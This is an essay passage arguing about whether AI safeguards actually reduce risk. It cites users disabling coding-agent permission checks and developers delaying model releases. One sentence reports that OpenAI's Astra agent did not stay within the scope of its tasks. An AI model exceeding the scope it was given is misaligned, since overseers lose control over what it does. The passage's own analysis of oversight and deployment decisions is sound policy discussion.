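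The usual defence of safeguards is that companies would otherwise deploy anyway with less protection. There is good evidence for this among users of coding agents. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and that users approved 97% of the requests they did see. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check partly because its engineers were tired of approving requests and tempted to bypass them. For these users the realistic alternative was an agent with hardly any supervision, so the safeguard probably reduced the risk.

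The evidence about the developers of the most powerful models is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI did delay its Astra model, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. The delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra about three and a half weeks after that report. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August while the company checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

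At least one company, then, sometimes waits to release a model until it trusts its safeguards. ITPro also reports that OpenAI won't release its next Astra model because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. If better safeguards changed the company's mind, people could use the model only because of them, and its developers couldn't defend the safeguards by saying the model would have been released anyway.
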